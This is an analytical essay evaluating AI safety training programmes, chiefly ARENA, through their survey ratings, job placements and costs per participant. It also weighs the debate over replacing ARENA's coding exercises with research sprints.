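The figures are 75% for MATS, 60% for TARA and 36% for the 2022 AI Safety Fundamentals course. The three programmes admitted very different people, so the figures don't show that MATS is twice as good as AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot's organisers accepted three-quarters of applicants, while MATS now accepts about one in 18. BlueDot's own estimate implies that its course raised the share of participants in the field by about six percentage points (20 people out of 342). The effect of MATS would be the same if 69% of its alumni would have entered the field without it. Nobody knows the real percentage,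 but it may well be high. In 2024, 30% of the MATS alumni who answered said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

The programmes also define success differently and measure it over different periods. TARA counts a place on a fellowship as a success, so someone who goes from TARA to MATS and then to a job counts as a success for both, although the field has gained only one researcher. BlueDot measured outcomes two years after its course, TARA measured them within one year, and MATS included alumni from any year before 2026.

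Kidd answers that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, and doesn't expect to be the only reason they enter it. That is a reasonable aim, but MATS should then report how many months the programme saves, which a placement rate doesn't measure. The closest it has come is asking alumni in 2024 about their publications. 14% said MATS had brought one forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months. These figures are alumni's guesses about what would have happened without MATS. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, including ARENA, has published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected.

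## Does the bootcamp work, and would something else work better?

ARENA surveys its participants just before the course and again on the last day, asking them to rate their competence in each subject from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (an expert). The staff then compare the averages. All 26 people who finished the eighth cohort took part, so the results don't have the gaps that make MATS's alumni figures hard to interpret.

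### What participants learn

| Subject | Rating before | Rating after | Participants' guess at weeks to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | about 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

ARENA also asked about particular tasks, and confidence in those rose more. Confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6, though the same people rated themselves only 6.0 in reinforcement learning as a whole. They felt able to rebuild what they had built in the notebook but were less sure of the wider subject, which is believable after one week.

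The last column is ARENA's measure of the time it saves. The staff asked how long each week's material would have taken to learn alone to the same standard, and the averages add up to

2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 9.6 weeks

for four weeks of teaching. The four cohorts before that guessed between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks, so participants consistently think that ARENA more than halves the time.

A big rise in ratings doesn't mean the teaching saved much time. Evaluations had the biggest rise of the four subjects, but participants thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, so the course saved them only a day or two. Some evaluations skills may just be quick to learn.

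The guesses also assume that people studying alone would have finished, so they understate ARENA's benefit to anyone who would have given up. One participant in the eighth cohort wrote that the main benefit wasn't speed, but that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". On average, TARA's participants gave themselves a less than 50% chance of finishing alone.

Self-ratings are useful for finding out which weeks went well and whether people leave more confident, which matters because confident people are more likely to start a project or apply for a job. But the ratings are weak evidence of skill, and without a comparison group they can't show how much of the gain came from ARENA. If similar people had gained *g* points in reinforcement learning over the same five weeks on their own, ARENA's effect on that rating would be 3.0 − *g*, but nobody has measured *g*.

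We can't be sure in which direction the ratings are biased. Some participants in the sixth cohort told ARENA that the surveys understated their progress, because at the start they hadn't known how much there was to learn and had rated themselves too high. ARENA then began asking participants whether, in hindsight, their first ratings had been accurate. In the eighth cohort most thought so, but a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, which would make the gains look too large. Only two thought they had rated themselves too high. A graded programming task on the first and last days would avoid much of this problem, but ARENA's reports include no results from one.

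### Who gets a job

Six people in the eighth cohort left with full-time AI safety jobs, and all six had received their offers before ARENA began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participant was at ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had the job yet. Another eight were applying for safety jobs, and five planned to apply.

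| Cohort | Participants | Already in AI safety work | Confirmed safety posts at the end | When the offers came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2024) | 33 | Not reported | 4 | Not reported |
| Fifth (2025) | 28 | 8 | 8 | Mostly before the course |
| Sixth (2025) | 27 | 1 | 4 | Not reported |
| Seventh (2026) | 29 | 3 | None reported | |
| Eighth (2026) | 26 | 8 | 6 | All before the course |

In all, 22 of 143 participants left with a confirmed post, and at least half of the 22 already had it when they arrived. ARENA says that people in the fifth cohort who already had offers came largely because the material would help them in those jobs. The two cohorts with the most people already in safety work also had the most confirmed posts. Four cohorts are too few to prove anything, but the number of posts seems mainly to reflect whom ARENA admitted.

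The number also has little to do with how well a cohort went in other respects. In the fourth cohort, four people had jobs and 24 others were applying or planning to. Participants in the seventh rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, higher than in any of the other four cohorts, but ARENA reported no confirmed jobs for them. Four were in hiring processes, one of them because they had attended.

The last day of a five-week course is too early to count jobs anyway, since hiring can take months. ARENA would have to ask participants again after six months or a year, as TARA did, but it doesn't seem to have published such a follow-up for any cohort. Individual successes are hard to interpret. Liza Tennant took part in the fifth cohort and was working at Google DeepMind by the time of the sixth. But Tennant already knew enough about reinforcement learning to give the fifth cohort a guest talk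 on it, so ARENA may have had little to do with the job.

### What a place costs

In a comment on the report on the fourth cohort, a reader complained that no one could judge ARENA's cost-effectiveness without knowing its budget, and asked for figures. ARENA replied that it was "among the most cost-effective technical AI safety training programmes", but gave no total. It argued that its participants were all very able, that it covered travel and housing but paid no stipends, and that four people had gone straight into safety jobs while 24 more were pursuing them.

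Able participants would probably do well with or without the course, so their ability isn't evidence that the money was well spent. Not paying stipends saves money, but participants bear part of the cost by going five weeks without pay. A commenter also cited a public grant of £245,895 and asked how four people had got through hiring so quickly and what would have happened without ARENA. ARENA doesn't seem to have answered.

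The grants allow a rough estimate of the cost per participant. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant of £245,895 comes to about £7,450 for each of the fourth cohort's 33 participants. For 2025, Open Philanthropy first announced £817,200, or about £9,700 for each of the 84 people in the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists the grant at £845,790 after an update that May, which raises the estimate to about £10,070 per person.

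These figures are right if each grant paid only for those cohorts and ARENA had no other income. ARENA counts the seventh cohort, which ran in early 2026, as part of its "2025 grant period". But some of the money may have paid for teaching material that anyone can use for free, in which case each place cost less.

If ARENA only saves people time, the funder paid £10,070 per participant to save what participants in those three cohorts guessed was nearly six weeks each. That is about £1,700 a week, equivalent to a salary of roughly £90,000, which seems reasonable if the guesses are right and participants go on to do useful safety work. If the aim is to bring more people into the field, the cost of each additional person depends on how many participants would have stayed out without ARENA. It would be about £30,000 if one in three would have stayed out, and about £100,000 if only one in ten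 would have.

BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £7,500 per additional person, less than a place on ARENA, but it didn't teach anyone to build or run models. TARA is the closer comparison. It taught much of ARENA's material for about A$900 a person, though it relied on volunteers and free venues.

ARENA also sees itself as a comparatively cheap way for people to find out whether AI safety suits them. The reader who had asked about costs doubted this, suggesting a hackathon would be cheaper. ARENA answered that a hackathon gives people some first exposure, but ARENA offers four weeks of thorough training, and that only two of the 33 had become less sure about AI safety. But that suggests few people are learning that the field is wrong for them. In the eighth cohort, average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7.

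### Research sprints instead of exercises

The most detailed criticism of ARENA is *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former participant and teaching assistant who is now a research manager at MATS. It proposes replacing the exercises with four week-long research sprints on interpretability, evaluations, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a topic of the participant's choice. MATS fellows would mentor the sprints. Applicants would study the notebooks beforehand and take an automated test on them. An optional opening week would cover practical skills such as setting up infrastructure, estimating how much computing power a job needs, and programming with AI agents.

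The central argument is that ARENA's exercises have little in common with research. Each exercise is small and self-contained, with one right answer and a prewritten test, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try and whether to believe the result. A further criticism is that ARENA has no time for much of the practical engineering, such as collecting and cleaning data, managing a cluster of processors, or tuning a model's settings, which the notebooks mostly take care of. This describes the exercises fairly and fits what employers told MATS about wanting people with research taste. But it doesn't follow that beginners should start with research. People often learn a skill in small pieces with quick feedback before they use it on a messy problem, and ARENA ends with a week of research for this reason.

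The author also cites the advice of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to study the relevant material and then start on small sprints. The author admits to giving little other justification for the claim that sprints would do more good. Nanda's advice is about when to stop studying, so it is a reason not to spend months on notebooks, but it is compatible with four weeks of them followed by a project.

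James Hindmarch, who runs ARENA, liked the idea of more week-long sprints, but not as a replacement for ARENA. Hindmarch thought early-stage people would need more help from teaching assistants on an open question than on an exercise. Another commenter expected participants to arrive rusty and spend much of each week relearning the material, so organisers would have to give them narrow projects of 20 to 30 hours with clear goals. The author had also argued that ARENA's dependence on teaching assistants kept it from growing, but dropped the point after Hindmarch said this wasn't the main obstacle.

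Another objection was that the entry requirement would keep out good programmers who don't have time for the notebooks, which would take most of a year at one every two weeks. The author replied that people don't have to finish them. As a participant, the author had worked on only two of the five large interpretability notebooks from the end of that week, but could later help others with the rest after skimming the opening of each. This is some evidence that later notebooks add less than earlier ones, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could skim them all.

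### Signalling or learning

The author also believes that ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programmes, for two reasons. First, many participants have already done safety research before they arrive. Second, at least four people from ARBOx, a two-week compressed version of ARENA in Oxford, have gone on to leading fellowships: one to the Anthropic Fellows Program, two to LASR Labs and one to MATS. If two weeks are enough for that, it is unclear what ARENA's other three weeks add.

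Four successes are weak evidence without the number of people who took ARBOx, which the author doesn't give. Hindmarch pointed out that these successes fit the opposite explanation equally well, since a structured course may make people better applicants. Another commenter thought that taking ARENA after MATS was evidence against signalling, because someone with MATS on their CV gains no prestige from adding ARENA and so presumably comes to learn something.

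In reply, the author conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word and described selection instead. ARENA, ARBOx and the fellowships all select for the same qualities, so the four would probably have won their fellowships anyway. Signalling would at least help the participants, but if the effect is all selection, their careers would have gone the same way without ARENA.

Hindmarch has some evidence against pure selection. ARENA looked at what happened to people it turned down and found that, for applicants near the borderline, attending made a difference. This is a good test because people just above and just below the line should be about equally able, so a later gap is more likely to come from ARENA. But ARENA hasn't published the comparison, and Hindmarch gave neither the size of the effect nor the number of people. Hindmarch also accepted that signalling could explain the difference,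 since those who got in had both the training and the ARENA name.

ARENA could learn more from people it accepted who then couldn't come. There were five in the fifth cohort, nine in the seventh and eight in the eighth. They passed the same selection but didn't get the training, and they can't list the course on a CV, though they could mention the offer. If they did as well as those who attended, selection would be a likelier explanation than training for the attendees' success.

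An organiser who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx thinks the signalling story is "at best incomplete". Participants rated the statement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills 9.15 out of 10 on average, much higher than statements about signalling. Those with more research experience found the course no less useful. However, people at the end of a course can't yet know how much its name will help them, and the organiser acknowledges that such ratings can mislead. ARBOx was running a six-month follow-up at the time.

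The organiser thought that much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which probably don't grow in proportion to the length of the course. This would explain how two weeks could achieve so much. The proposal recommends ARBOx over ARENA because it gives people much of the benefit in 40% of the time. The organiser agreed that many participants get more than 40% of the benefit, but said that those with five weeks free would still learn more at ARENA. Of 19 ARBOx participants who answered a survey, 14 were happy with the length and five wanted a longer course.

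An unsigned analysis of applications to the MATS fellowship (2026) found that coding-test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. ARENA also selects partly by a coding test, so admission to ARENA may be a poor sign of research ability. But mentors rated only people who had been admitted, most of whom presumably scored well, which makes any real link harder to see. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of earlier safety experience each applicant listed, and found that the count barely predicted whether mentors ranked them. This suggests that adding another programme to an application doesn't help much, though the analysis didn't look at ARENA separately.

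### Coding by hand when agents write code

An alumnus of both ARENA and MATS, replying to the proposal, doubted that the exercises carry over to research at all. The alumnus thought a week would be enough to teach the most valuable material, chiefly how transformers work, and said that solving the other problems had not made them a noticeably better researcher. For them, the hard parts of research were choosing questions and designing experiments, while ARENA mainly teaches the technical side of writing code, which coding agents are taking over. They had gained more from the confidence, the friendships, the people at LISA and the validation of getting in.

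This is one person's experience, and the eighth cohort answered differently. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine-learning skills and 12 mentioned connections. But they answered on the last day, while the alumnus had since done research at MATS and could judge what had been useful there. The alumnus's answer is therefore worth more on this question, even though it comes from one person.

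Coding agents can now write most of what a notebook asks for, which weakens the case for the exercises as practice in producing code. The better argument for the exercises is that they teach people to check code. Someone who has written a transformer's mask by hand has a fair chance of noticing when an agent leaves it out, and employers had told MATS that beginners often miss an agent's mistakes. The alumnus agreed that the underlying knowledge matters but thought people would pick it up while doing research. No one in the debate had evidence on whether writing code by hand makes people better at supervising agents.

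If the aim is to teach checking, ARENA could keep the exercises where mistakes are hard to spot and let agents do more of the rest. Participants might also practise finding errors that staff have planted in an agent's code. Lessons on working with coding agents were among the eighth cohort's most frequent requests for new material.

### Where the two sides still differ

Hindmarch and the author agree that ARENA is better than doing nothing. Hindmarch expects four weeks of sprints to work better than the current course for people who already know the material, but doubts that many such people would apply, because people struggle to get through the notebooks alone. The author thinks most people who attend ARENA could do a solid sprint without it.

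The survey results mostly support Hindmarch's view. On arrival, the eighth cohort rated itself 3.7 in interpretability and 4.3 in PyTorch, the software needed for almost any sprint. But eight of the 26 participants came from AI safety work or fellowships, and some of them may well have learned more from sprints.

Hindmarch also argued that another research programme would add less, because there are already many of them and fewer programmes that teach skills. The count is right, but the fellowships turn away most applicants, so many people who want to practise research can't get a place. The fellowships are limited by senior researchers' time, and a week-long sprint with a MATS fellow as mentor would take up little of it.

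It is still disputed whether the people ARENA admits would learn more from four weeks of sprints than from four weeks of exercises. Hindmarch and the author both said this was hard to measure. ARENA could test it by teaching everyone transformers, randomly assigning half the cohort to sprints and half to exercises, and asking outside researchers to mark the capstones without knowing who was in which group. With about 13 people in each half, only a large difference would show up in one cohort, so ARENA would probably have to repeat the trial several times.
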